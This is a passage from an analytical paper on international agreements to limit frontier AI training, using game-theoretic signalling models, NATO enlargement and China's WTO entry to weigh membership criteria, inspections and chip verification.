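In a hypothetical example, three states have one developer each. Two of the states form a strict club that reduces each of their developers' risk of causing a disaster to 2% over some period. The third state stays outside, and its developer's risk is 20%. If the risks are independent, the probability of avoiding disaster is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80, or about 77%. A looser agreement that included all three states might only reduce each developer's risk to 6%, but it would raise the probability of avoiding disaster to 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94, or about 83%.

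| Arrangement | Risk from the two club developers | Risk from the third developer | Probability of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict club of two | 2% each | 20% | 77% |
| Perfect club of two | 0% | 20% | 80% |
| Looser agreement among all three | 6% each | 6% | 83% |

Even if the two members eliminated their own risk, the outsider would still limit the total to 80%, so no improvement inside the club can make up the difference. The looser agreement remains better than the strict club until each developer's risk exceeds about 8.4%, more than four times the risk the club allows its members.

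If the third developer were more careful, with a risk of 10% instead of 20%, the result would reverse and the strict club would beat the looser agreement, reaching about 86%. The two arrangements break even when the outsider's risk is about 13.5%. So a founder who favours the strict club has to argue that the excluded state would be fairly safe on its own, which is hard to reconcile with excluding it for seeming too unreliable.

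The assumption that the risks are independent probably makes the club look better than it is. If its members saw the outsider pulling ahead, they might cut corners to keep up, which would raise their risk above 2%. On the other hand, membership might give the third state access to technology that made its developer more dangerous. The founders could address this by admitting that state to the agreement on training limits without sharing their most advanced methods.

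### The states that a limit on AI cannot leave out

Recent proposals for limits on frontier AI require both the United States and China to take part. The draft agreement on superintelligence gives the most detailed reasons. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that regards superintelligence built with anything like current methods as a threat to human survival. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* puts the American lead at around seven months.

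A deal between the United States and China would last longer, but the Institute's researchers don't think it would be enough either. Without enforcement elsewhere, they expect the next closest developer to catch up, probably in a couple of years. An agreement therefore has to include both countries from the start and eventually reach every country where somebody could build superintelligence.

The draft's reach has to be so wide because its limits are low. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, a count of arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the ban would allow. The draft would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen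 of those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. If that few chips are worth monitoring, many countries could host a violation, and a group of the world's leading AI powers would cover only the largest sites.

The draft agreement uses both rewards and pressure to bring other countries in. States that join could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that hold out could face sanctions. Export controls would keep chips and chipmaking equipment from non-members, and as a last resort members could disrupt a project heading towards superintelligence. This matches what Mitchell and Keilbach would predict from victims who are stronger than the states they want to influence. The draft's prediction that nearly every country would follow the two leaders is plausible for small states that depend on imported chips, but the ozone negotiations give a reason to doubt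 that pressure would work on a country with a large economy and its own AI industry.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* starts with a larger group, China and the members of NATO. According to the paper, every state capable of hosting frontier development would probably sign eventually, but its plan allows for some weaker ones staying out. The paper suggests that if a non-signatory later gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories, this could count as a fundamental change of circumstances, which in international law can justify leaving a treaty. An agreement may therefore fail because of a state that its founders thought too minor to include.

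Founders can get some of the advantages of a small group without restricting membership. The United Nations, for example, gives nearly every state a seat but only five a permanent veto. The draft agreement similarly limits its executive council to the United States and China so that the council can change the rules quickly as the technology develops. The council may later add states with significant power or specific leverage over AI. A small council makes decisions easier but doesn't make compliance more likely, because just as many governments can cheat. The draft relies on inspections, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers for compliance.

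Because the draft directs its penalties at the offending state, the other members could sanction a minor member that broke the rules and keep the cap in place among themselves. This avoids the problem that Downs and Rocke identified. If the United States or China broke the rules, the other would have little reason to go on complying, and the agreement would probably collapse. The agreement might survive violations by many of the states that a large membership adds, but its survival depends mostly on these two, which it could not exclude. Both governments would know this when they negotiated the terms of entry, and neither would have much reason to accept a demanding test from a group that could not go ahead without it.

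## The price of admission as a test of intentions

Most states have less leverage over the terms of entry than the United States and China, but they too will join only if membership is worth more to them than what they must give up for it. M2 relies on this calculation. A cooperator accepts a demanding condition because it expects years of benefit from an agreement it means to keep, while an exploiter would lose more by meeting the condition than it could gain by cheating. The members can then treat any state that joins as a probable cooperator and take risks with it that they wouldn't take with an outsider, such as sharing sensitive research.

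The underlying model comes from Spence's (1973) labour economics paper *Job Market Signaling*, which considers an employer who can't tell how productive applicants are. Anyone can claim to be productive, so the employer looks at education instead. In Spence's example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and another is worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive group 1 and the more productive group half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive workers won't study if 2 − y* < 1, and the more productive workers will if 2 − y*/2 > 1, so any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups.

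In this example, education teaches workers nothing useful. It works as a signal only because it costs the more productive workers less, which Spence treats as the critical assumption. If it cost everyone the same, everyone would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing. Spence also notes that raising y* within the range hurts the more productive workers and leaves the others unaffected. For founders, this means any part of the price above the minimum needed to deter exploiters is wasted.

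An employer hires people repeatedly, sees how they perform and corrects mistaken beliefs. The founders of an AI agreement would have few applicants to learn from, and might discover only when a member cheated that they had set the price of admission too low.

### When a price separates cooperators from exploiters

For an entry condition to admit only cooperators, a cooperator must gain more from membership than it loses by meeting the condition, and an exploiter must gain less than it loses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that k measures how demanding the condition is. A cooperator gains 10 from membership and loses 4k by meeting the condition. An exploiter gains 14, because it gets the benefits of membership while also cheating, but it loses 10k.

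The exploiter joins if 14 > 10k, or k < 1.4. The cooperator joins if 10 > 4k, or k < 2.5. Both therefore join when k is below 1.4, only the cooperator joins when k is between 1.4 and 2.5, and neither joins when k is above 2.5.

The result changes if the exploiter also pays only 4k, because it would then join until k reached 3.5, well after the cooperators had stopped joining.

| Entry condition | Cooperator's net gain | Exploiter's net gain if it pays 10k | Exploiter's net gain if it pays 4k |
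|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| k = 2 | 2 | −6 | 6 |
| k = 3 | −2 | −16 | 2 |

No price separates the types in the last column. A harder test would make the membership worse, since only exploiters would join at k = 3. The exploiter gains 1.4 times as much as the cooperator, so a price can work only if each unit of k also costs the exploiter more than 1.4 times as much, which means more than 5.6 instead of 4.

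Even at the lowest price of admission that deters the exploiter, a cooperator gives up 5.6 of the 10 it gains. If the members would lose 30 by admitting an exploiter, and they count what cooperators give up as a loss, the test is worth having only when they think the chance that an applicant is an exploiter is above about 16%. M2 therefore links restrictive membership to uncertainty, since states that are nearly sure of each other have no reason to impose such a burden.

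The test may also turn away cooperators who think AI is fairly safe. If such a state gained only 5 from membership, it would drop out at k = 1.25, before the price was high enough to deter the exploiter, so no price in this example could exclude the exploiter without also excluding that state.

Success can also undermine the test. Suppose the members, now confident in each other, start to share their most advanced methods, which raises a cooperator's gain to 12 and an exploiter's to 32. The exploiter would then pay up to k = 3.2 and the cooperator only up to 3, so no price would separate them any longer. The test can support deeper cooperation only while a cooperator would pay more than an exploiter.

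### Asking more of those with most to gain

*International institutions* (Martin, 2017) explains why members might charge for entry instead of relying on punishment afterwards. Institutions have only a limited ability to punish members that break their commitments, so the commitments are weak. A price charged before entry can reveal which applicants are serious. Martin's model predicts that members will charge more when an applicant could gain a lot by reneging later. In the example above, if the exploiter's gain rose from 14 to 20, the minimum price would rise from 1.4 to 2.

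The model also predicts a higher price for an applicant that expects large benefits from future cooperation. This may be partly because members have more room to raise the price for such an applicant. In the example, a cooperator gaining 15 instead of 10 would tolerate a k of up to 3.75. Martin finds these predictions consistent with empirical work on peacekeeping and the WTO. However, the WTO evidence could also have another explanation. Davis found that members set harder terms for rivals, which they would also do if they simply wanted to hold those rivals back.

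Under Martin's prediction, an AI agreement would set the highest price for the states with the most advanced AI industries, because they could gain most from a secret training run. They are also the states whose absence would weaken the agreement most. The founders could reduce the price by strengthening the penalties for cheating. If penalties cut the exploiter's expected gain from 14 to 8, a k of 0.8 would deter it, and the cooperator would pay 3.2 instead of 5.6.

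### What an AI arrangement could charge

Opening data centres to inspectors is the most promising condition of admission because it interferes directly with what an exploiter wants to do. Cooperators and exploiters both risk exposing commercial and military secrets, but an exploiter may also have to give up its secret training run. *Decoding Intentions*, a brief from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, recognises the cooperator's side of this problem by listing tensions between transparency, privacy and security among the trade-offs of costly signals. A cooperator with sensitive military work in its data centres could lose nearly as much from inspection as an exploiter would.

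The exploiter's extra cost also depends on whether inspectors can catch it. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate on-site inspection as highly effective but invasive, and recommend reserving it for high-risk cases because it takes so much labour. They also describe how inspections can fail. An American indictment in 2026 alleged that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro smuggled servers to China and left non-working replicas, with copied labels and serial-number stickers, for inspectors to find. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A government could stage a far more elaborate deception. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes physical inspection as deployable now, but cites a finding by Brundage and colleagues that the highest levels of assurance, which include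 continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception, are not yet feasible.

An exploiter could also open its declared sites to inspectors and train elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect states to bring most existing chips under an agreement by declaring them when they join. Outsiders could only partly check these declarations. According to the paper, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands to millions had no known owner. Satellites can reliably detect facilities that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. The draft agreement on superintelligence would restrict clusters of more than 16 H100s. Inspection could therefore be a strong test for an agreement about very large training runs but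 a weak one for an agreement with such a low limit.

Reporting where chips are is much less burdensome than admitting inspectors, and on its own it burdens honest and dishonest states about equally. Its value is in helping inspectors, who can confirm that the right chips are present only if they have a record of which chips should be there, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. Reports are harder to falsify if members can test them remotely, for example by measuring how long a chip takes to respond to servers in known locations. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, and count it among those that could be in use within about a year.

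The United States already attaches reporting conditions to chips, but it imposes them on buyers and sellers, not members of a group. It requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. Under a January 2026 rule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), exporters seeking case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 must identify their customers' remote users in certain countries. Location reports alone would miss those users, since a company can rent a chip without moving it. In November the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China and other arms-embargoed countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). An AI agreement that required chip reports would also need to cover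 remote use.

Publishing the results of safety tests on AI models is a weaker test of intentions. A state planning to cheat could publish honest results for its known models while secretly training another. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that a rival would need to believe both that the known systems are safe from its point of view and that no unknown systems exist. Published tests address only the first, though they could still help states agree on how dangerous AI is.

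Binding domestic law falls somewhere in between. A government that writes a training cap into law, with penalties for its companies, makes a real sacrifice. But an exploiter could exempt its military or not enforce the law against its own projects. The law would then burden it no more than a cooperator. Public opinion may not prevent this. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish leaders for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to benefit. A law would better distinguish exploiters from cooperators if courts or foreign inspectors could enforce it against the government itself.

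The best available price is probably inspection combined with chip records that other members can check.

### When exploiters value entry most

Patell and Guest show how badly a sacrifice can fail as a test of intentions when the potential prize is very large. They study a different problem, in which a state about to gain overwhelming power through AI wants to persuade a rival not to attack first. But the rival, like the founders of an agreement, must judge whether a sacrifice proves good intentions.

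In the model, war costs the state c. An aggressive state would gain V by dominating its rival, while a restrained one would gain nothing. Suppose the rival attacks unless the state first spends an amount m that it can never recover. The restrained state will spend up to c to avoid war. The aggressive state will spend up to V + c, because peace also gives it time to become dominant. It will therefore match any payment the restrained state would make, so the rival cannot infer the state's intentions from the payment.

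Access to advanced chips and models could create the same problem for an AI group. An exploiter might value them most, because it would use them to pursue an advantage that a cooperator doesn't want. The group could respond by offering less. Suppose again that both types pay 4k, and that withholding chips and models cuts the cooperator's gain from 10 to 8 and the exploiter's from 14 to 6. A price between 1.5 and 2 would now admit only cooperators, even though both types pay the same.

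Withholding chips may keep out cooperators too, because chips are one of the few rewards that could bring a reluctant state into an agreement. Even without chips, an exploiter could take advantage of the other members' restraint by racing ahead.

### When a rich state can simply pay

Whether a state will pay a price in money depends on its wealth as well as its intentions. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters reported that American officials were considering requiring foreign countries to invest in American AI data centres or provide security guarantees in return for exports of 200,000 or more AI chips. The Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule on global chip permits later that month, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Such an investment requirement might have benefited the United States, but it would have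 revealed little about a wealthy buyer's aims. If a rich exploiter feels a payment only a tenth as much as other exploiters do, its cost in the original example falls from 10k to k, and it will join at any k below 14, whereas ordinary cooperators drop out at a k of 2.5.

Patell and Guest add that AI could make today's large sums look trivial if it brings rapid economic growth. They see more promise in costs that a state can recover by behaving well. For instance, a state might place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its commitment. Suppose an applicant deposits 20, and having the money tied up costs it 2. A cooperator pays only the 2. An exploiter that expects an 80% chance of being caught faces an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4, which is more than the 14 it would gain. If the chance is only 50%, the expected cost falls to 11, so the exploiter joins and cheats.

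A deposit may also change behaviour without revealing intentions. In one outcome of Patell and Guest's formal model of penalties for breaking a commitment, both types accept the penalty and keep their commitment, if the penalty is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. Theorists call this pooling, because the types act alike. The founders would get compliance, but they would not know which members to trust with anything more valuable than the deposit.

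A state's intentions can also change after it joins. New leaders take office, and existing ones may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. Patell and Guest show that a signal that would be convincing from a state with stable aims can fail when those aims may change. A signal sent only at entry is especially vulnerable to this problem, whereas inspections have to continue for as long as the agreement does. A member that turned aggressive would have to start refusing or deceiving inspectors, and either would give the other members a chance to notice.

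## How a selective group looks to the states left outside

Members learn something about each applicant from the entry conditions. States outside the group also watch who gets in and on what terms, and draw their own conclusions about the members. In *Trust Building, Trust Breaking*, Kydd (2001) studied the enlargement of NATO, the American-led military alliance, into central and eastern Europe after the Cold War, and worked out when those conclusions are likely to be unfavorable. The study supports M2, but it also describes a cost that M2 leaves out. Entry criteria can build trust between a group and its new members while reducing the trust of a powerful outsider, in this case Russia.

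### What NATO asked of its applicants

NATO's membership criteria included democratization, civilian control of the military, and settling disputes with neighbours over borders and ethnic minorities. Kydd treats these as sacrifices a state must make to join. Renouncing a claim to a neighbour's land is a small sacrifice for a government that wants quiet borders, but a large one for a government that hopes to press the claim later.

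NATO (1995) described the conditions more loosely in its official study on enlargement. It said there was no "fixed or rigid list of criteria" and that the allies would decide each case by consensus. Settling disputes peacefully would be "a factor" in whether to invite a state. The alliance invited Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1997 and admitted them in 1999. Seven more states joined in 2004, including the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union.

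The criteria may not have sorted applicants as well as the theory suggests. Marten (2020), in *NATO enlargement*, points out that the applicants saw meeting NATO's criteria as a first step towards the European Union and its economic benefits. A state with no particular wish to cooperate on security might have met the criteria for that reason. Some members have also become more authoritarian since they joined. And NATO may simply have preferred states that shared its liberal values, as the political scientist Frank Schimmelfennig argues.

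### How the outsider updates its beliefs

The players in Kydd's model are the West, the East and the candidate allies. The West moves first and offers the candidates security guarantees that depend on their behaviour, unconditional guarantees, or none. The candidates then cooperate or defect, for instance by settling or pressing a border dispute. A conditional guarantee gives them a reason to cooperate, whereas an unconditional one protects them even if they defect. Finally, the West and the East each decide whether to cooperate with the other.

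The East has to make that decision without knowing which of four types of West it faces:

- An *isolationist* West is well disposed towards the East and does not want to protect new allies.
- An *internationalist* West is also well disposed towards the East, and will protect candidates that behave cooperatively.
- A West with *limited aims* would exploit the East, but it too wants only cooperative allies.
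- An *expansionist* West would exploit the East and wants allies however they behave.

The isolationist offers nothing and the expansionist offers unconditional guarantees. The other two types both set conditions, so when the East sees conditional enlargement it can rule out one type it would have welcomed and one it feared. Its belief that the West is well disposed becomes

p(internationalist) / [p(internationalist) + p(limited aims)].

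Suppose the East initially assigns a probability of 0.6 to the West being well disposed, split equally between internationalist and isolationist. The outcome then depends on how the East divides the remaining 0.4.

| | Hostile West probably has limited aims | Hostile West is probably expansionist |
|---|---|---|
| Internationalist | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Isolationist | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Limited aims | 0.3 | 0.1 |
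| Expansionist | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Belief that the West is well disposed, before | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| After conditional enlargement | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The alliance's growth makes the East more suspicious in the first case but reassures it in the second, even though the alliance moves closer to the East's border in both. The second case is reassuring because the East expected a hostile West to take any ally it could get. When the West turns away a state with a useful army because that state mistreats a minority, it gives up an advantage that an expansionist would have taken.

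In general, conditional enlargement reassures the East if a well-disposed West is more likely to choose it than an ill-disposed one. In both cases, a well-disposed West sets conditions with a probability of one half. For an ill-disposed West, the probability is three quarters in the first case and one quarter in the second, so conditional enlargement reassures the East only in the second case.

Offering no guarantees would reassure the East even more than offering conditional ones, because in this model only an isolationist offers none. The result assumes that expansionists don't disguise themselves. If a third of them set conditions in order to look internationalist, the East's belief in the second case becomes 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1), which is 0.6 again, so the reassurance disappears. Strict criteria are more convincing than lenient ones partly because an expansionist that adopted them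 would have to turn away allies it wanted.

### Why the dilemma arises only at middling trust

A fall in trust matters only if it changes what the East does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the East gains 9 by cooperating with a well-disposed West and loses 11 by cooperating with one that exploits it. The East will cooperate if it thinks the probability that the West is well-disposed is at least 11/(9 + 11), or 0.55. In the first case above, enlargement lowers that probability from 0.6 to 0.5, so the East stops cooperating.

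If the East had started at 0.8, with the same split among the types, conditional enlargement would have lowered its belief to about 0.73 and cooperation would have continued. If it had started at 0.4, there would have been no cooperation even without enlargement. With these numbers, enlargement ends cooperation only when the East's initial belief is between 0.55 and about 0.65. Within that range, an internationalist West must give up either its new allies' security or the East's cooperation. Outside it, the West can enlarge without changing what the East does.

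### The later debate about NATO and Russia

Russian leaders objected early to NATO's plan to enlarge. *Evaluating NATO enlargement* (Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, 2020) quotes President Boris Yeltsin telling Bill Clinton in 1995 that he saw "nothing but humiliation for Russia" in the plan. The Clinton administration tried to make enlargement easier for Russia to accept. It delayed concrete steps until after Russia's 1996 election, and in 1997 NATO and Russia signed an agreement in which NATO said it had no plan to put nuclear weapons on new members' territory.

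Relations nevertheless deteriorated, and scholars disagree about how much NATO enlargement contributed. According to Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson, its effect is hard to judge partly because governments were discussing enlargement in the early 1990s, but relations worsened most in the 2000s. Any answer also depends on a guess about what would have happened if NATO had not grown.

Marten makes the most detailed case that enlargement was a secondary cause. The number of Russian troops and heavy weapons in the districts facing NATO fell steeply from 2000 to 2010, while the alliance was growing, and rose sharply only in 2014, when Russia intervened in Ukraine. This trend is hard to reconcile with the claim that the Russian military felt newly threatened. However, the data are not public, and Marten takes the trend from Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy secretary general of NATO.

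The polls are mixed on whether NATO enlargement reduced Russians' trust. Russians' opinion of the United States dropped sharply in 1999, 2003, 2008 and 2014, the years of the conflicts in Kosovo, Iraq, Georgia and Ukraine, but not in 2002, when seven states were invited to join NATO, or in 2004, when they joined. But in almost every survey from 1997 onwards, more than half of Russians said their country had reason to fear NATO members, and that share barely changed when new members joined. If trust was already that low, Kydd's model would predict that there was little cooperation left for enlargement to destroy. The polls can't show whether the first plans for enlargement, in 1994, had lowered that trust.

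A group's other conduct can outweigh its entry criteria, as it did in Kosovo. In 1999 NATO bombed Serbia without approval from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia had a veto. Suppose that conditional enlargement had raised Russia's belief that the West was friendly to 0.75, and that Russia thought a hostile West three times as likely as a friendly one to bomb Serbia without that approval. The bombing would have lowered the belief to 0.5.

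Marten's own explanation is that Russia resented its declining status, and that enlargement was one of many signs of that decline. This is a problem for Kydd's account. In the model, the East worries that the West will exploit it, and evidence about Western intentions can relieve that worry. Such evidence does not address a government's resentment over lost influence. Chatham House reports a former senior British official's remark that, in hindsight, no amount of reassurance seems to have been enough to change Russia's perception. That view is favorable to the officials who offered the reassurance, but it fits Marten's explanation.

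The argument became more heated after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. An essay at Russia Matters treats the invasion as a preventive war, fought to keep Ukraine out of NATO before its growing military ties with the alliance made it harder to defeat. In *NATO Did Not Cause Putin's Imperial War*, Goldgeier and Taylor (2025) reply that President Vladimir Putin's imperial beliefs explain the war much better than NATO enlargement does, although they accept that enlargement helped worsen relations with Russia. They also argue that Ukraine was not close to joining NATO when Putin decided on war in 2021.

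Both sides have to account for NATO's 2008 summit in Bucharest, where the allies declared that Ukraine and Georgia "will become members of NATO". France and Germany had opposed even giving the two countries a formal plan for joining, and the declaration set no date. Promising membership to states that had yet to meet the conditions looked more like an expansionist's unconditional offer, but the promise gave neither state any protection.

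NATO enlargement probably did make relations with Russia worse, but the evidence doesn't show that it was decisive, or that it did so mainly by changing Russia's estimate of Western intentions. It is also unclear which type the West was. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson describe an unstated assumption behind the policy that Russia might come to accept a larger NATO, and that if it didn't, a larger NATO would be better placed to compete with it. An internationalist West and one with limited aims could both have reasoned that way. The model is more useful for working out what an outsider can learn from a group's criteria than for explaining what went wrong with Russia.

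### What the model implies for AI groups

A state left out of an AI group would ask, much as Kydd's East does, whether founders who meant it no harm would have chosen these criteria. Criteria tied to conduct, such as opening data centres to inspectors, are fairly reassuring. Founders who care about safety have an obvious reason to adopt them, while founders who mainly want to get ahead of a rival would find them a nuisance, because they would have to submit to inspection themselves and turn away any friendly state that refused.

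A membership rule that every leading AI state but one already satisfies is poor evidence that the founders mean well. Hostile founders could adopt it without giving anything up, and it would produce exactly the membership they want. The excluded state could reasonably conclude that the founders chose the rule to keep it out.

Some invented probabilities show how much this could matter. The outsider again starts with a belief of 0.6 that the founders are well disposed. Suppose it thinks well-disposed founders would choose an inspection rule 60% of the time and hostile ones 30% of the time. If the founders choose that rule, the belief rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75. Suppose it also thinks well-disposed founders would choose the all-but-one rule 20% of the time and hostile ones 80% of the time. If the founders choose that rule instead, the belief falls to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.32), or about 0.27.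 The all-but-one rule also makes the dilemma harder to avoid. With the earlier threshold of 0.55, it would end cooperation with any outsider whose initial belief was between 0.55 and about 0.83.

Beijing already objects to American-led technology groups that exclude it. It could judge the founders' motives by checking whether their membership rule had ever kept out a friendly state. NATO partly passed that test, since several willing applicants had to wait until 2004. Vague criteria make the test harder to apply, because outsiders can't tell whether a state was kept out because it failed a condition or because the members didn't want it. Founders who want the discretion that NATO's study gave the allies should expect outsiders to be less reassured.

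Good criteria might still not be enough, because an AI group could threaten an outsider in a way that NATO's new members did not. Marten argues that enlargement weakened NATO by adding exposed states such as the Baltic countries, and that Russian specialists knew this. An AI group that pooled chips and research would probably become stronger. In the earlier example, the East lost 11 if it trusted a hostile West. If the members' lead in AI raised that loss to 36, an outsider would cooperate only if it put the probability that they were not hostile at 0.8 or more, so the 0.75 reached under the inspection rule would be too low. Founders could reduce the loss by having members share safety research but not work that makes systems more powerful.

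The model leaves out two things that matter for AI. The first is the possibility that the East could join. James Baker, a former American secretary of state, said repeatedly that Russia would be welcome in NATO if it made the necessary political changes, but in the game the East cannot accept or refuse such an offer. If an outsider could join an AI group by admitting inspectors, the members would learn something from its decision, and the outsider would have less reason to think the rule was aimed at it. The offer would do little good if the outsider could never realistically accept it.

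The second is that the East has no part in setting the criteria. Russia had no part in setting NATO's, and NATO's study ruled out giving any outside country a veto over enlargement or a right to oversee it. But if Marten is right that Russia mainly resented its lack of influence, having no say was a large part of the grievance, and a model in which the outsider only reacts can't capture that. Similarly, a government might consider a group's AI inspection rule fair and still reject it because rivals wrote it without its input.

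## Bringing rivals in to learn what they want

A group that cares how its rules look to a powerful outsider could let the outsider in. The members would admit a state whose intentions they doubt, start with cooperation in which cheating could do little harm, and raise the stakes if the state behaved well. M2 predicts the reverse. Admitting the state first would let members learn what it wants during its first years of membership, rather than through an entry test.

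### What conduct reveals that an application does not

Membership gives other states a record of a government's behavior over time, whereas an application shows only what it will promise and pay on one occasion. In a group that tests AI models, the other members could see whether a state sent capable engineers, whether it reported failures in its own companies' models, whether its results matched everyone else's, and what it did when a rule became inconvenient.

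Suppose the members initially think a new member is as likely to be an exploiter as a cooperator. (This section's examples all use invented numbers.) Suppose also that they have a 30% chance each year of catching an exploiter cheating, and never accuse a cooperator by mistake. After five years without a violation, the probability that the state is a cooperator is

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7^5),

or about 86%. An application that both types would submit would have left it at 50%.

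But an exploiter that understood the plan would have a reason to behave well until the stakes were high. If its restraint cut the yearly chance of catching it to 5%, five clean years would raise the members' confidence to only 56%.

Whether an exploiter waits to cheat depends on how fast the stakes grow. Suppose it gains nothing by complying, s by cheating now, and g times as much by cheating next year. It cheats now if s > δgs, or g < 1/δ, where δ is again the weight it gives to next year's benefits. With a weight of 0.8, it cheats at once if the stakes grow by less than 25% a year, and the members find out while the damage is still small. A more patient exploiter, with a weight of 0.95, cheats at once only if the stakes grow by less than about 5% a year.

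The members of an AI agreement can't fully control that growth, because AI keeps improving. For example, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling every seven months, which means it more than triples in a year. If the gain from breaking a training limit grew even a quarter as fast, an exploiter with a weight of 0.8 would do better to wait. Starting small therefore suits cooperation whose value the members can set themselves, such as exchanging particular test results, better than it suits a limit on training.

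### What the members expose

The most obvious thing a member with uncertain intentions could take is information. In *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) consider what government testing institutes could safely tell each other. An institute might want to withhold details of a model's architecture, or techniques for drawing out its full capabilities, because others could use them to build more powerful systems. Sharing its testing software, its definition of an AI incident, or its experience of getting started would carry very little risk.

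Members learn little about a rival's intentions by sharing low-risk material with it. If a state handles a definition of "incident" responsibly, that shows little, because there was nothing worth stealing. Sharing test results would reveal more, but some results concern national security, such as how well a model can assist a cyberattack. Adan and colleagues also warn that companies may be less willing to let an institute test their models if they know the results will be shared more widely.

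Members can choose which files to share, but they will find it harder to limit a newcomer's influence over the rules. A state with a vote can help weaken a standard, and in a body that decides by consensus it can block any change it dislikes, including one meant to stop its own cheating. Admission is also hard to undo, since institutions rarely expel members. Founders who want to learn from a rival's conduct should therefore be slower to grant votes than access.

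### Admitting the most committed states first

A more cautious way to grow is to start with the states that want the most cooperation. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders may do well to admit others in sequence, according to their preferences. They address a trade-off between breadth and depth, in which a larger group has to settle for weaker commitments.

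Suppose five states prefer AI safety rules with strictness levels of 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. They start with no rules, and any change needs the support of at least four fifths of the members. If all five negotiate together, they settle on 4, because only three of them want anything stricter. If the two states that want the strictest rules start alone, they settle on 8. They can then admit the others one at a time, provided each would rather join at 8 than stay out. Even when all five are members, only three would vote to relax the rules, one short of the four needed.

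This is what Downs and colleagues call a structure-induced equilibrium, an outcome that depends on the institution's rules as well as on what its members want. Under simple majority voting, the same five states would end up at 6 whether they joined together or in sequence. The outcome also requires a benefit that outsiders can't get, because otherwise the state that prefers 2 would never accept 8.

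Downs and colleagues evaluate the argument with evidence from the European Union and twenty environmental agreements. The European case fits well, since six states founded the original communities in the 1950s and later entrants had to accept the existing rules. But those entrants badly wanted access to a large market, and they did the founders little harm while they waited. A state with a large AI industry might need the founders less and could do great harm before it joined.

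The strategy also assumes that founders know the order in which to admit states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom rank states by how much cooperation they want, but founders who are unsure of a state's motives do not know how much it wants. Sequential admission can still help, because founders can learn from how a state behaves as an outsider before they admit it, possibly including how it responds to being kept waiting.

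### Whether membership changes states or only sorts them

When a member state behaves well, membership may have changed it, or it may be a state that would have behaved well without joining. In 1996 the same three scholars raised this problem about the high rates of compliance that others had found with international agreements. They argued that many agreements require little more than states would have done without them.

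A dispute over the International Monetary Fund shows how hard it is to tell whether a commitment changes states' behavior or attracts states that would have behaved that way anyway. States that accept Article VIII of the Fund's charter agree to give up restrictions on payments for everyday international transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons found in 2000 that governments that had accepted the article were less likely to impose such restrictions. Jana von Stein replied in 2005 that those governments already differed from the rest when they accepted it, and that accounting for this removed most of the apparent effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared governments that had been similar before some of them accepted the article, and still found an effect.

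If membership only sorts states by their aims, a member's good conduct is a fair guide to what it wants. Founders get better behaviour but learn less from it if membership restrains states that would otherwise cheat, because those states might stop behaving well when the restraint weakened.

Membership might also change what a state wants. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston studied China's participation in arms control and regional security bodies from 1980 to 2000 and argued that taking part made some Chinese officials more committed to working through such bodies. One of his main cases is China's signing of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, which limited its own weapons programme. However, the officials who attend meetings may have little say when their leaders are seriously tempted to cheat.

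### China in the World Trade Organization

Both sides of this argument cite China's entry to the WTO. China applied to rejoin the WTO's predecessor in 1986 and became a WTO member in December 2001. Accession negotiations are partly a way to learn about an applicant. Kennard (2017), in *The Politics of Expertise*, models them as an attempt to find out how formal rules will change what states and companies do. The terms of entry give outside observers only imperfect information, because they also reflect what the negotiators wanted.

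The members admitted China cautiously. China's terms of entry let them use special protection against surges of Chinese imports for twelve years and provided for regular reviews of its compliance. But the members also gave China secure access to their markets from the beginning and a say in a body that works by consensus.

Critics of China's entry into the World Trade Organization (WTO) argue that its members admitted an exploiter. American supporters of entry, including President Bill Clinton, had hoped that it would make China's economy freer and its politics more open. In January 2018 the Office of the United States Trade Representative told Congress that the United States had "erred in supporting China's entry" on terms that failed to produce an open, market-oriented economy. Its complaints included industrial subsidies and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. WTO rules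 cover some of these practices poorly, so China could keep many of its formal commitments and still disappoint other members.

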